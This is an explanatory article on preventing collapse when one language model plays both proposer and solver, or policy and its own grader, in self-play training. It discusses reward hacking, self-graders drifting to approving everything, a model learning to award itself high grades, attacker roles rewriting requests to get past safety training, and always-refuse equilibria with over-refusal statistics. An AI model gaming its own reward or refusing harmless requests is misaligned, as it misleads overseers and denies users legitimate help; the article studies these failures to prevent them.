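# Preventing collapse when one model plays both sides of its own training

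## What is a shared-weight training loop, and what counts as collapse?

A shared-weight training loop trains a language model by having one set of weights play two or more roles whose outputs determine each other's reward. The roles differ only in their prompts. In one common arrangement, the model writes a task as the proposer, then attempts it as the solver. In another, it produces an answer as the policy, then grades that answer as the overseer. Researchers build these loops because human-written tasks and human grading are slow and expensive, and a model that supplies both for itself could in principle keep training for as long as computing power is available. However, reward can rise without the model getting better at anything. For example, the solver can earn full reward because the proposer writes tasks too easy to teach it anything, or the policy can earn it because the overseer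 approves every answer.

The idea is older than language models. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in the early 2000s explored a pair of agents in which one invented questions for the other to answer. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2017) gave the scheme its usual name, asymmetric self-play. One agent, Alice, sets tasks for another, Bob. Alice is meant to choose tasks that Bob still finds hard, so that the pair produce a curriculum without outside help. OpenAI applied this to robotic manipulation in 2021. According to *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025), that version rewarded the proposer when the solver failed and the solver when it succeeded.

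The second arrangement is related to iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* for problems too hard for a person to judge directly. It builds the training signal for a hard problem by combining solutions to easier ones. In the variant that *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes, a human answers a question with a model's help, the model learns to imitate the result, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. The model therefore learns from answers it helped to produce, though a human still does some of the work. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model do the grading itself. Over three rounds, Llama 2 70B judged its own responses and trained on those judgments, and it improved at both following instructions and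 judging.

### Two running examples

The Absolute Zero Reasoner, which Zhao and colleagues built from open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, is a clear example of one model acting as both proposer and solver. Each task comes from a triplet of a Python program, an input, and the program's output. The type of task depends on which part is hidden. In deduction, the solver predicts the output from the program and input. In abduction, it looks for an input that would make the program produce a given output. In induction, it sees half of a set of input–output pairs and a short description, and must write a program that also works on the hidden half.

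A round starts with a prompt that shows the model a few of its own past tasks and asks for a different one. For induction, the proposer takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description for it. Python runs the program, and the task enters the pool only if the program returns something without an error, uses no packages from a list of risky ones, and gives the same output on two runs. The model attempts the task under a solver prompt, Python checks the answer, and the rewards from both roles update the same weights. A badly formatted response loses a point, and a wrong but well-formatted one loses half a point.

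Zhao and colleagues started the loop with one trivial program, a function that returns its input. A 7-billion-parameter coding model's combined coding and mathematics average then rose from 40.2 to 50.4 without any human-written training tasks. Collapse is therefore a risk in these loops but not inevitable.

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues at the AI company Cohere, 2026) is the running example of a model that grades its own answers. Its tasks are instructions with several requirements, such as "exactly three bullet points, mention Paris, do not use the word *travel*". A separate model turns each instruction into a checklist beforehand. The model being trained writes an answer, and then the same weights, under a different prompt, answer yes or no to each item. In the simplest version, the reward is the fraction of yeses, so an answer that meets two of the three requirements should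 earn 2/3, but the reward may be wrong because nothing outside the model checks the verdicts during training.

### How rewards change the weights

Both examples use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries something, receives a reward, and shifts towards whatever earned more. The standard tool is the policy gradient. Take a prompt x and a sampled answer y, and let π_θ(y | x) be the probability that the model with weights θ gives to that answer. The update for this sample is

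(R − b) · ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x)

where R is the reward and b is a baseline, roughly the reward one would have expected. The gradient term is the direction in weight space that makes the answer more likely. If the reward beats the baseline, the weights move that way; if it falls short, they move the opposite way. What matters is therefore the difference R − b, which people call the advantage.

Someone has to supply the baseline. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network for it, usually about as large as the model itself. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped that network and introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

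A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

With four samples and rewards of 0 or 1, the arithmetic looks like this.

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the first row, the update strongly reinforces the one success and mildly discourages each failure. In the last two rows, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and the prompt contributes no reward gradient. The denominator is also zero, and implementations add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes. GRPO as Shao and colleagues defined it also penalizes drift from a reference model.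 That penalty still applies, but it only pulls the model back towards the reference model.

This is why practitioners care so much about task difficulty. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, sampled 16 answers to every candidate problem before training and kept only the problems that the model solved between 1 and 15 times. This is also one reason practitioners use large groups of samples. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than competing algorithms, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers in its group. Shao and colleagues used 64 samples per prompt.

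The third row of the table describes both a solver that has mastered a task and an overseer that approves everything, and the formula cannot distinguish between them. In either state, every sample gets the same reward, so the reward produces no weight update that would move the loop out of that state.

Zhao and colleagues trained the Absolute Zero Reasoner with a separate baseline for each combination of role and task type, six in all, rather than with GRPO. A deduction task that the solver always gets right therefore still produces positive advantages as long as the solver does worse on other deduction tasks. The task's gradient disappears only when all rewards for that combination of role and task type are equal.

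The proposer's reward is usually one minus the solver's pass rate, so if the solver succeeds on 2 of 8 attempts, the proposer gets 0.75. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, used this unmodified form with eight fresh attempts per task. However, it gives the maximum reward for impossible tasks. Zhao and colleagues fixed this by setting the reward to zero when the solver always fails, and also when it always succeeds. Their formula still gives the highest reward at the lowest success rate above zero, although they describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, the proposer gets 0.875 for a task solved once and 0.5 for one solved four times, even though the solver's GRPO advantages are largest on average when half the attempts succeed. Chen and colleagues avoided this bias towards hard tasks by giving the proposer 1 if some but not all of the solver's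 answers match the most common one, and 0 if they all match or all differ.

In the plain form, if the proposer and solver use the same answer key, their expected rewards add up to one, so one role gains only what the other loses. Most variants break this property. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that "self-play" is the wrong description for language models, because the game is not zero-sum and looks more like a self-generated curriculum. Both roles can do well together, even on worthless tasks.

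### What collapse looks like

Collapse is a lasting state in which the loop's own reward is high or flat while performance on an outside measure stalls or falls. It can't be detected from the reward alone. When Dash and colleagues ran their self-grading loop without any safeguard, the measured reward improved, but accuracy on IFEval, a benchmark that checks responses with fixed rules, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400.

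Whether a collapse is detected can depend on the choice of outside measure. In one experiment, Pu and colleagues let 40% of the tasks that failed a validity check into training. Accuracy on the kind of task the model was training on fell to 0.4%, while the average over a broader mix of tests was slightly above its starting value.

Collapse takes several forms, and each leaves a different trace.

| Form | What happens | Observable sign |
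|---|---|---|
| Trivial or repetitive tasks | The proposer keeps to tasks that the solver has mastered, or reissues old ones with small changes | Pass rate near 100%; a growing share of near-duplicates |
| Malformed or ambiguous tasks | Tasks do not run, or have no single right answer | Two runs of one program disagree; fewer proposals pass a validity check |
| Agreement on wrong answers | The solver's samples converge on one answer whether or not it is true | Agreement near 100% while accuracy against a true key falls |
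| Always-yes | The overseer approves nearly every answer | Approval near 100%, even for planted wrong answers |
| Always-refuse | The overseer rejects nearly everything, or the policy declines nearly every request | Approval near zero for known good answers; refusals of harmless requests |
| Cycling | Each role adapts to the other's latest habit and loses older skills | The model fails tasks that its own earlier copies could do |

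Pu and colleagues deliberately produced two of these forms. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to propose Python programs and predict their output, starting from about 14% accuracy, and switched off the check that a program runs and gives the same output twice. When the solver's reward came from real execution, the proposer drifted toward programs whose output depends on hash randomization, on how Python displays decimals, or on side effects. The recorded "right" answer to such a task is partly luck, and accuracy fell below 1%. Accuracy also fell below 1% when the reward came from agreement among the solver's own samples. Within roughly 200 steps, nearly all the samples agreed and nearly all were wrong, so the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy was close to its maximum of 1.0.

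Other rewards drawn from a model's own outputs also carry this risk. Rahman and colleagues note that prolonged training on them can lead to reward hacking, where the reward rises without better work behind it, and to a collapse in performance. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation, arguing that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's favourite answer towards 1, which is learning if that answer is right but happens even if it is wrong. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat and colleagues (2025) expect voting to help for as long as the majority is more accurate than a single sample. Once every sample agrees, the two are equally accurate and the vote provides no further training signal. Voting has worked in some cases, such as when Chen and colleagues used it to raise accuracy on three-digit multiplication from 79% to 95%,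 but *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes the question of when training without labels succeeds as unsettled.

Always-refuse is the opposite of always-yes, but it also produces zero advantages under GRPO, because all rewards are zero. A loop could end up there by overcorrecting for always-yes. Dash and colleagues counter always-yes with a penalty on approvals, and they warn that too heavy a penalty may suppress the yes verdicts that the policy needs in order to learn.

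Cycling is easiest to see in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always adapts to the opponent's last move keeps changing and never improves. A proposer could likewise move from string puzzles to recursion, then return to string puzzles once the solver has gotten worse at them. Liu and colleagues found that the amount of learnable information in self-generated coding tasks varied substantially from one iteration to the next, which shows instability but not a cycle.

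A fall in policy entropy is often called entropy collapse, but it is at most a warning sign of the collapse discussed here. Policy entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs, and it tends to fall during reinforcement learning. A solver that puts all its probability on the right answer has zero entropy but has not collapsed. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama models kept more diverse outputs than Qwen models throughout training but generalized worse, so diversity doesn't necessarily protect a model either.

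"Model collapse" usually refers to what happens when each generation of a model trains on text from the previous one, so that rare material gradually drops out of the distribution. Copying errors are enough to cause this, without a reward or a second role. Collapse in a shared-weight loop happens because the optimizer raises a reward that no longer tracks the goal. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, lists self-confirming loops, model collapse and diversity collapse as three separate failure modes. The term is used loosely, however. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* applies "Model Collapse" to its result about majority votes, which should be classed as agreement on wrong answers.

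### Where a safeguard can act

A designer can intervene at six points in the loop:

- The gradient. A stop-gradient treats one role's output as a constant during the update, and separate adapters (small trainable additions to a frozen base model) give each role some weights of its own.
- The opponent. The current model can face a snapshot, meaning a saved earlier copy of itself, or a whole population of them.
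- The reference model. A KL penalty charges the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a fixed reference.
- The reward. A grounded reward comes from something that the model cannot change, such as program execution, whereas an intrinsic reward comes from the model's own outputs.
- The data. A gate decides which proposed tasks may enter the training pool at all.
- Outside labels. People, or some other trusted source, check a small share of the tasks or verdicts.

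## Why does sharing weights make collapse easier, and why share them at all?

The obvious alternative to sharing weights is to train a separate model for each role, as *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) does for its proposer and solver. The main drawback is that a second trainable model of the same size roughly doubles the memory needed for weights, gradients and the optimizer's running averages. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) give this as one reason for having a single 3-billion-parameter Llama model both write instructions and follow them. Their other reason, for which they cite earlier work, is that training against a separate adversary is notoriously unstable.

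In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced Self-RedTeam, which trains one model to attack and defend itself. The attacker rewrites a request to get past the defender's safety training, the defender responds, and a separate classifier judges the result. This used no more GPU memory than training the defender alone on a fixed set of attacks, but it took 44–48% longer because the model had to write new attacks during training.

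When a model grades its own answers, developers also don't need to train a separate reward model and keep it in memory. This applies only when one of the shared roles is the overseer. Self-RedTeam still gets its rewards from WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier, and Kuba and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

The more interesting argument for sharing is that skills may transfer between roles. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model, OPT-Zero, to write and solve optimization problems, such as planning production with limited labour and materials. The proposer writes a description of the problem, a mathematical formulation and code to solve it. The solver sees only the description and has to reconstruct the formulation and code. Optimization software such as Gurobi checks the work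 of both. Since both roles write formulations and code, practice in one should help with the other.

The results suggest that training a model in one role improves it in the other. When Jiang and colleagues trained the model only as a solver, it also got better at proposing problems with correct code. When they trained it only as a proposer, it averaged 69.1% as a solver across six benchmarks, whereas Qwen3-8B, a close relative of the model they started from, scored 59.9%. Training both roles raised the average to 81.6%. But every trained version shares weights, so the comparison doesn't show that sharing works better than using two models. The proposer's prompts also included a changing sample of earlier problems, which may explain some of its improvement.

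*Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, found that average accuracy was 30.4% with shared weights and 47.8% with separate ones. Freezing the proposer and training only the solver gave 41.7%, so sharing was worse than not training the proposer at all. The paper attributes this to interference between the two roles' gradients. The result may differ from OPT-Zero's because the roles in *Tool-R0* have less in common. The proposer has to invent varied user requests, while the solver has to produce exact tool calls.

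### Two objectives, one set of weights

Zero-sum games are a good place to examine this interference, because the roles' interests are directly opposed. Let V(a, d) be the defender's average reward, where a stands for the weights used when attacking and d for the weights used when defending. The attacker's average reward is −V. With two models, the attacker adjusts a to lower V, and the defender adjusts d to raise it. In a shared-weight loop, a and d are the same vector θ, so the two objectives are

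J_D(θ) = V(θ, θ)

J_A(θ) = −V(θ, θ)

The two objectives add up to zero for every θ, so the gradient of their sum is also zero. An optimizer that fully differentiated both objectives and added the gradients would never change the weights.

Practical methods avoid this by differentiating one role at a time. They hold the attacker fixed when calculating the defender's gradient, and hold the defender fixed when calculating the attacker's:

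g_D = ∂V/∂d

g_A = −∂V/∂a

Both derivatives are taken at a = d = θ, and the update follows g_D + g_A, which is usually not zero. For example, Kuba and colleagues compute one loss from the probabilities of the proposer's queries and another from the probabilities of the solver's answers. They treat the rewards in both as constants and add the losses before taking a single step.

A toy example shows the difference. Suppose θ is a single number and V = d − a, so each role does better with a higher number. With shared weights, V is always zero, and so is its full derivative. But g_D and g_A are both 1, so every step raises θ. Both roles keep improving even though neither gains on the other, as designers of these loops hope.

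La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, argue that something worse happens in practice, and that sharing weights reduces the pressure that the attacker puts on the defender. They consider a step that improves only the defender's objective and use a first-order approximation to estimate its effect on the attacker's:

J_A(θ + η∇J_D) ≈ J_A(θ) + η⟨∇J_A, ∇J_D⟩

Here η is the learning rate, and the angle brackets denote an inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction and negative when they point in broadly opposite ones. La Malfa and colleagues interpret the formula as showing how one role's update can affect the other. But if these gradients are full derivatives, ∇J_A is −∇J_D, and the inner product is −‖∇J_D‖². The formula then means only that the attacker loses what the defender gains, which is true of any zero-sum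 game.

It is more informative to use the role-wise gradients that training actually follows. A step along g_D changes the attacker's objective by approximately

η(−‖g_D‖² + ⟨g_A, g_D⟩)

The first term is the attacker's loss from facing a better defender, which it would suffer even if it had its own weights. The second term exists only because the weights are shared, and the algebra doesn't determine its sign. If it is positive, learning to defend also makes the model better at attacking, as in the toy example, where the two terms cancel out. If it is negative, learning to defend makes the model worse at attacking.

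La Malfa and colleagues also base an argument on the sign of the reward. When the defender resists an attack, the update makes the safe response more likely and the attack less likely, so they expect the model to avoid attacks it can already handle instead of finding stronger ones. However, an attacker with its own weights would also move away from attacks that fail. When an attack succeeds, the update makes the attack more likely and the harmful response less likely. La Malfa and colleagues say these two changes collide and leave both roles stuck in a middle ground, but the changes apply under different prompts, and a large network may learn both. Self-RedTeam also normalizes each role's advantages separately, so the sign of the raw reward doesn't determine the direction of an update.

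The claim that pressure fades therefore depends on experiments. La Malfa and colleagues tested attackers against the base model they were trained from. Self-RedTeam's attackers, which share weights with the defender, succeeded 18% of the time at 3 billion parameters and 9% at 7 billion, compared with 35% and 24% for attackers with their own adapters. This is evidence that shared-weight attackers are weaker, but it is weaker evidence about why, because the adapter version also trains far fewer parameters. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) measured the two roles' gradients directly and interpreted their cosine similarity of −0.005 as conflict, but the z-score was only −1.04, so the similarity is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

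The pressure doesn't disappear entirely, either. Liu and colleagues found that Self-RedTeam reduced the attack success rate against a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 74.2% to 37.2% on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts. Training the defender on a fixed set of attacks reduced it only to 50.5%. A shared-weight attacker can therefore be useful even if a separate one would be stronger.

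### Why convergence doesn't guarantee a useful model

La Malfa and colleagues make a second argument, about where training could end up. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. In the game they analyse, the defender gets −1 for an unsafe response, zero or more for a safe one, and exactly zero for a refusal. Always refusing can then be part of an equilibrium:

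1. A defender that refuses everything gets zero whatever the attacker sends, so the attacker can't gain by changing its prompts.
2. Suppose the attacker sends only malicious prompts, for which no safe response pays more than zero. Answering them pays zero at best and −1 at worst, so the defender can't gain by answering.
3. Neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, so the pair is an equilibrium.

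The second step works only if the attacker never gives the defender a chance to earn a positive reward. La Malfa and colleagues motivate this condition by keeping the attacker close to a reference attacker that already meets it. They measure closeness by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. They prove that if this distance is at most δ, the defender's best possible reward rises by at most 2δ. But even a small rise would make answering worthwhile, so they also have to assume the best possible reward stays at zero.

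The other extreme is a defender, called an oracle, that gives the best possible response to every prompt, handling malicious ones safely and answering benign ones helpfully. An attacker facing an oracle also does best by sending only malicious prompts, because benign ones would give the defender a positive reward.

| Defender's strategy | Reward on malicious prompts | Reward on benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
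| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 |
| Oracle | 0 | Above 0 |
| Comply with everything | −1 | Above 0 |

If the attacker sends only malicious prompts, a defender that refuses everything earns the same reward as an oracle that refuses only malicious prompts. The two differ only on benign prompts, which this attacker never sends, so the reward can't steer training towards the more useful defender.

This argument shows that a useless equilibrium exists, but not that training is likely to reach it. It also applies equally to two separate models, because it doesn't depend on shared weights. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) starts its attacker and defender from different checkpoints and freezes one while training the other, but it still mixes benign requests into the defender's training to prevent it from refusing everything.

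Always refusing is also compatible with the theorem that Liu and colleagues use to motivate Self-RedTeam. Under this theorem, if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to every possible prompt is safe, as judged by the reward model. To prove this by contradiction, suppose the defender gave an unsafe response to some prompt. The attacker could send that prompt every time, so at equilibrium the defender's average reward could be no higher than −1. But the defender could get zero by refusing everything, so it would have a reason to change its strategy, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

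The proof assumes that the defender can always refuse and that refusing is always safe, so a defender that refuses everything satisfies the theorem. Liu and colleagues say that the theorem describes a property of an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training will reach one. The theorem also applies to an idealized zero-sum payoff, which is simpler than the reward they use in training.

That training reward makes refusing everything much less attractive. The defender gains or loses one amount depending on whether its response is harmless, and another depending on whether it was right to refuse or answer. The attacker gets the opposite of both, so it can win by getting the defender to refuse a benign request. If both amounts are 1, the defender gets 2 for refusing a harmful request, 2 for safely answering a benign one, and 0 for refusing a benign one. Since half of the starting requests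 are benign, a defender that always refuses would average 1, while one that refuses only harmful requests would average 2. Always refusing is therefore not an equilibrium, as long as the classifier is accurate and benign requests remain benign after rewriting.

Liu and colleagues add two shaping terms to the reward. One rewards both roles for using a format that separates private reasoning from the public answer. The other rewards the attacker for preserving the original request's intent, whether harmful or benign. This second term matters because an attacker that made every request harmful would recreate the conditions for the always-refuse equilibrium.

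The shaping terms are not zero-sum, so the theorem doesn't directly cover them. Liu and colleagues treat them as soft penalties for using disallowed strategies. As the penalties become infinitely heavy, the game becomes a zero-sum game restricted to the allowed strategies, which the theorem covers. With large but finite penalties, the solution is only approximately an equilibrium of that restricted game.

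These measures reduce over-refusal but don't always prevent it. Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with 98.4% of benign requests written to look harmful, but with only 52.8% after self-play without private reasoning. After the full method, which includes private reasoning and extra supervised training on ordinary conversations, it complied with 93.6%.

### Shared mistakes

All of this assumes that the judge is reliable. A model that grades its own answers can also collapse because it may be most lenient on the answers it finds easiest to write. For example, if it miscounts bullet points when writing a list, it may miscount them in the same way when checking the list.

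The harm from such a blind spot depends on how often the policy makes the mistakes that the overseer misses. Suppose that one kind of mistake accounts for 90% of a model's wrong answers and another for 10%, and that the overseer catches only one kind. It will reward 10% of wrong answers if it misses the rare kind, and 90% if it misses the common kind. Sharing weights makes the overseer more likely to miss the common kind, because whatever causes that mistake may also hide it from the overseer.

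Under GRPO, this can train the model away from correct answers. In a group of four answers, three might contain the common mistake and one might be correct. If the overseer approves the three wrong answers but rejects the correct one because it looks unfamiliar, the correct answer gets an advantage of −1.73, and the update makes it less likely.

A separate judge can still make errors. With one off-the-shelf reward model, Kuba and colleagues found that their solver learned to answer most queries in Python, even when this clearly wasn't helpful. But if a separate judge is fixed, its standards at least stay the same while training pushes the policy toward the judge's weaknesses. When the policy and judge share weights, each policy update also changes the judge, so its standards can shift even if nobody trains it to be more lenient.

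Shared mistakes could survive some external checks too. In OPT-Zero, Gurobi calculates the best solution to the proposer's mathematical formulation, but the solver sees only the written description. If the description leaves out a constraint that the model habitually assumes, the solver may fill it in and match Gurobi's answer, even though another reader would reach a different one. Separate adapters might not fix this, because the proposer and solver would still inherit the same assumptions from the base model.

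## Does cutting the gradient between roles prevent collapse?

The easiest safeguard to add is a stop-gradient, which uses a quantity's value in an update but ignores how changing the weights would change that value. In a loop where a model grades its own answers, the stop-gradient naturally goes on the overseer's verdict. The update can then raise the reward by improving the policy's answers, but not directly by making the overseer more lenient.

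### A toy overseer

Suppose a policy gives a good answer with probability g. The overseer approves good answers with probability 0.9 and bad ones with probability b, and each approval pays 1. The average reward is

R = 0.9g + (1 − g)b

At g = 0.5 and b = 0.3, the reward is 0.60. An optimizer can raise it by increasing g, which is real improvement, or by increasing b, which is leniency. To compare the two, it helps to express each probability as a logit, the logarithm of its odds, because networks usually adjust probabilities on that scale. A small change in g's logit changes g by g(1 − g) times as much, and likewise for b. The reward therefore pushes on the two logits with these strengths:

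Better answers: g(1 − g)(0.9 − b) = 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15

Leniency: b(1 − b)(1 − g) = 0.21 × 0.5 = 0.105

The push towards leniency is already 70% as strong as the push towards better answers, and the balance gets worse as the overseer becomes more lenient. At b = 0.8, the push towards better answers is only 0.025, while the push towards leniency is 0.08. Once b passes 0.9, bad answers receive more reward than good ones, so training makes the policy's answers worse. The model gets the highest possible reward in this example, 1, by giving only bad answers and approving all of them.

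A stop-gradient on the verdict removes the 0.105. If g and b depend on different weights, b stays at 0.3 and the policy keeps improving. But if they share weights, an update that raises g can also move b. Let k be the rise in b's logit for each unit rise in g's logit. For small steps, k is the inner product of the two logits' gradients divided by the squared length of the gradient of g's logit, so it measures the same kind of overlap between roles as the previous section's inner product. It could be negative, in which case practice at answering makes the overseer stricter with bad answers.

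If k is positive, the overseer gets more lenient even though nothing in the update rewards leniency. The policy improves until b reaches 0.9, when good and bad answers earn the same reward and the update no longer favours better answers. The table shows where this happens if k stays constant and the overseer keeps approving 90% of good answers.

| k | Share of good answers when progress stops | Reward at that point |
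|---|---|---|
| 0 | Approaches 100% | Approaches 0.9 |
| 1 | 95% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 73% | 0.9 |
| 6 | 62% | 0.9 |

The final reward is the same in every row, so a designer who watched only the reward couldn't tell a nearly perfect policy from one that gets more than a third of its answers wrong.

### The evidence from image models

The clearest isolated test of a stop-gradient comes from image recognition. *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) introduced SimSiam, a method for training a network on images without labels. SimSiam takes two randomly altered versions of an image, such as different crops, and turns each into a vector. Training makes the two vectors point in the same direction, so that the network learns to recognize what the versions have in common. But the network could also make the vectors match perfectly by producing the same useless vector for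 every image.

SimSiam passes one of the vectors through a small extra network, the predictor, and trains the result to match the other vector. A stop-gradient makes the other vector a fixed target. The two vectors then swap roles, and the loss averages both comparisons.

Chen and He removed the stop-gradient and left everything else unchanged. The loss quickly reached its minimum of −1, which means perfect agreement, and the outputs became constant. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification benchmark, was 67.7% with the stop-gradient and 0.1% without it, which is no better than random guessing among 1,000 classes. Both runs included the predictor and the normalization layers, so these weren't enough to prevent collapse on their own.

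They also measured how much the outputs varied between images. With the stop-gradient, the standard deviation of each coordinate stayed near 1/√d, where d is the number of coordinates. Vectors of length one that point in all directions would have roughly this standard deviation. A constant output has a standard deviation of zero, so this measurement reveals the collapse even though the loss looks excellent.

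SimSiam is a simplified version of BYOL ("bootstrap your own latent"), which also uses a stop-gradient but takes its targets from a slowly updated copy of the network. *Denoising Cosine Similarity* (2023) reports that Chen and He found performance remained competitive without this copy. The slow copy is therefore not essential for avoiding collapse in this setting.

But a stop-gradient isn't sufficient alone either. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) reports Chen and He's argument that it has no useful effect if the predictor just returns its input. To see why, let z₁ and z₂ be the two vectors, both of length one. One half of the loss moves z₁ towards a fixed z₂, and the other half moves z₂ towards a fixed z₁. Together, they produce half the update the network would get without a stop-gradient, so it still collapses.

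A language-model loop could undo the effect of a stop-gradient in a similar way. Suppose one step trains the policy to satisfy the overseer, and the next trains the overseer to agree with the policy. Each step holds one role constant, but together the steps still move the two roles towards agreement, whether or not the answers are right.

The position of the stop-gradient also matters. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) examines a mirrored version of SimSiam that has the stop-gradient on the wrong side and collapses. The paper separates each output into a part shared by all images and a part specific to the image. In SimSiam, the mismatch between the predictor's output and its target adds a gradient that counteracts the shared part, whereas the corresponding gradient in the mirrored version contributes to collapse.

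Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, studied this question in simple linear networks, where training is easier to analyse. They found that the predictor, the stop-gradient, the slow copy and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) all affect whether training collapses. From this theory they developed DirectPred, which calculates a linear predictor from the statistics of its inputs instead of training it. On ImageNet, DirectPred beat a trained linear predictor by 2.5 percentage points after 300 passes through the data and by 5 points after 60. This is good evidence that the theory applies at least partly to larger networks.

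In *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025) removed some of the assumptions in that analysis. They prove that, in the linear case, minimizing the original loss always leads to collapse unless training uses a stop-gradient or a slow copy. With either one, training has equilibria other than collapse. These are generally stable, so training that starts close to one will settle there. They also show that neither procedure minimizes the original loss or any other smooth function, so a falling loss is not a reliable sign of progress.

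### Why this transfers only partly to language models

SimSiam's loss depends smoothly on both vectors, so without a stop-gradient, the optimizer can directly change the target. A policy-gradient loop works differently, because the reward is a number that the trainer attaches to sampled text. For an answer y and a verdict v on prompt x, the full gradient of the average reward would be the average of

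R · [∇_θ log π_θ(y | x) + ∇_θ log π_θ(v | x, y)]

The answer term makes rewarded answers more likely, and the verdict term does the same for rewarded verdicts. In the toy example, the answer term averages to the push of 0.15 and the verdict term to the push of 0.105. Standard policy-gradient training uses only the answer term, so it already treats the reward as a constant, and adding a stop-gradient would change nothing.

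Cutting the gradient between roles doesn't prevent collapse. For example, Pu and colleagues calculated their agreement reward by comparing sampled answers, so no gradient could flow through it, and accuracy still fell below 1%. Kuba and colleagues' method, described in the previous section, also cuts the gradient, as do the equations that La Malfa and colleagues give for self-play.

A designer needs to add the stop-gradient deliberately in at least two cases. One is when the reward is the probability that the overseer outputs "yes" and the trainer differentiates that probability directly. The other is when the model writes an answer and its grade in a single response. If the trainer applies the reward to every token, it also reinforces the grade, so the model learns to give itself high grades. Excluding the grade's tokens from the update fixes this.

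The same mistake would have a different effect in a proposer–solver loop. If the proposer gets a higher reward when the solver fails, and the update also applies that reward to the solver's tokens, the solver will learn to fail. Updating each role only with its own reward prevents this, but it can't stop changes from spreading through the weights they share. Preventing that requires separate weights for each role.

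### Separate adapters on a frozen base

Training two adapters on one frozen base model is the more memory-efficient way to do this. An adapter changes a weight matrix W into W + BA, where B and A are two much thinner matrices. If W is 5,000 by 5,000, it has 25 million entries. A rank-32 adapter uses a 5,000-by-32 matrix and a 32-by-5,000 matrix, and training changes only their 320,000 combined entries.

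La Malfa and colleagues used this design in Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, the adapter method from the previous section. They adapted the code of Self-RedTeam, in which one fully trained model both attacks and defends, and kept its prompts and WildGuard reward classifier. The attacker and defender each have their own adapter in the attention and feed-forward layers. Updating the attacker's adapter leaves the defender's weights unchanged, so k in the toy example would be zero. The roles still affect each other through the prompts and responses they produce, as they are supposed to in self-play.

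They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. For each defender, the table shows how often adversarial prompts from the safety benchmark WildGuardTest succeeded, and the average accuracy on five reasoning and knowledge tests.

| Model size | Measure | Original model | Self-RedTeam | Two adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Attack success | 28.2% | 23.4% | 12.2% |
| 3 billion | Test accuracy | 74.5% | 67.1% | 73.8% |
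| 7 billion | Attack success | 27.9% | 17.8% | 16.9% |
| 7 billion | Test accuracy | 85.0% | 81.8% | 84.7% |
| 14 billion | Attack success | 14.6% | 11.6% | 13.1% |
| 14 billion | Test accuracy | 87.4% | 87.8% | 87.4% |

The advantage of separate adapters shrinks with model size and then reverses. La Malfa and colleagues compared their two-adapter defender with Self-RedTeam on seven measures of whether a model resists harmful requests. At 3 billion parameters, the two-adapter defender did better on all seven. At 7 billion, each method did better on three, and they tied on one. At 14 billion, Self-RedTeam did better on five. La Malfa and colleagues describe their method as competitive at this size, which is fair, but the results don't support the stronger claim that a safety game needs separate weights.

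The adapters did preserve other skills better in the smaller models. Self-RedTeam's accuracy on a commonsense test fell from 69.9% to 50.3% at 3 billion parameters, while the adapter version scored 70.0%. At 14 billion, the adapter version scored exactly the same as the original model on all five tests, so the adapters may have changed the larger model very little. That would also help explain why they improved its safety less.

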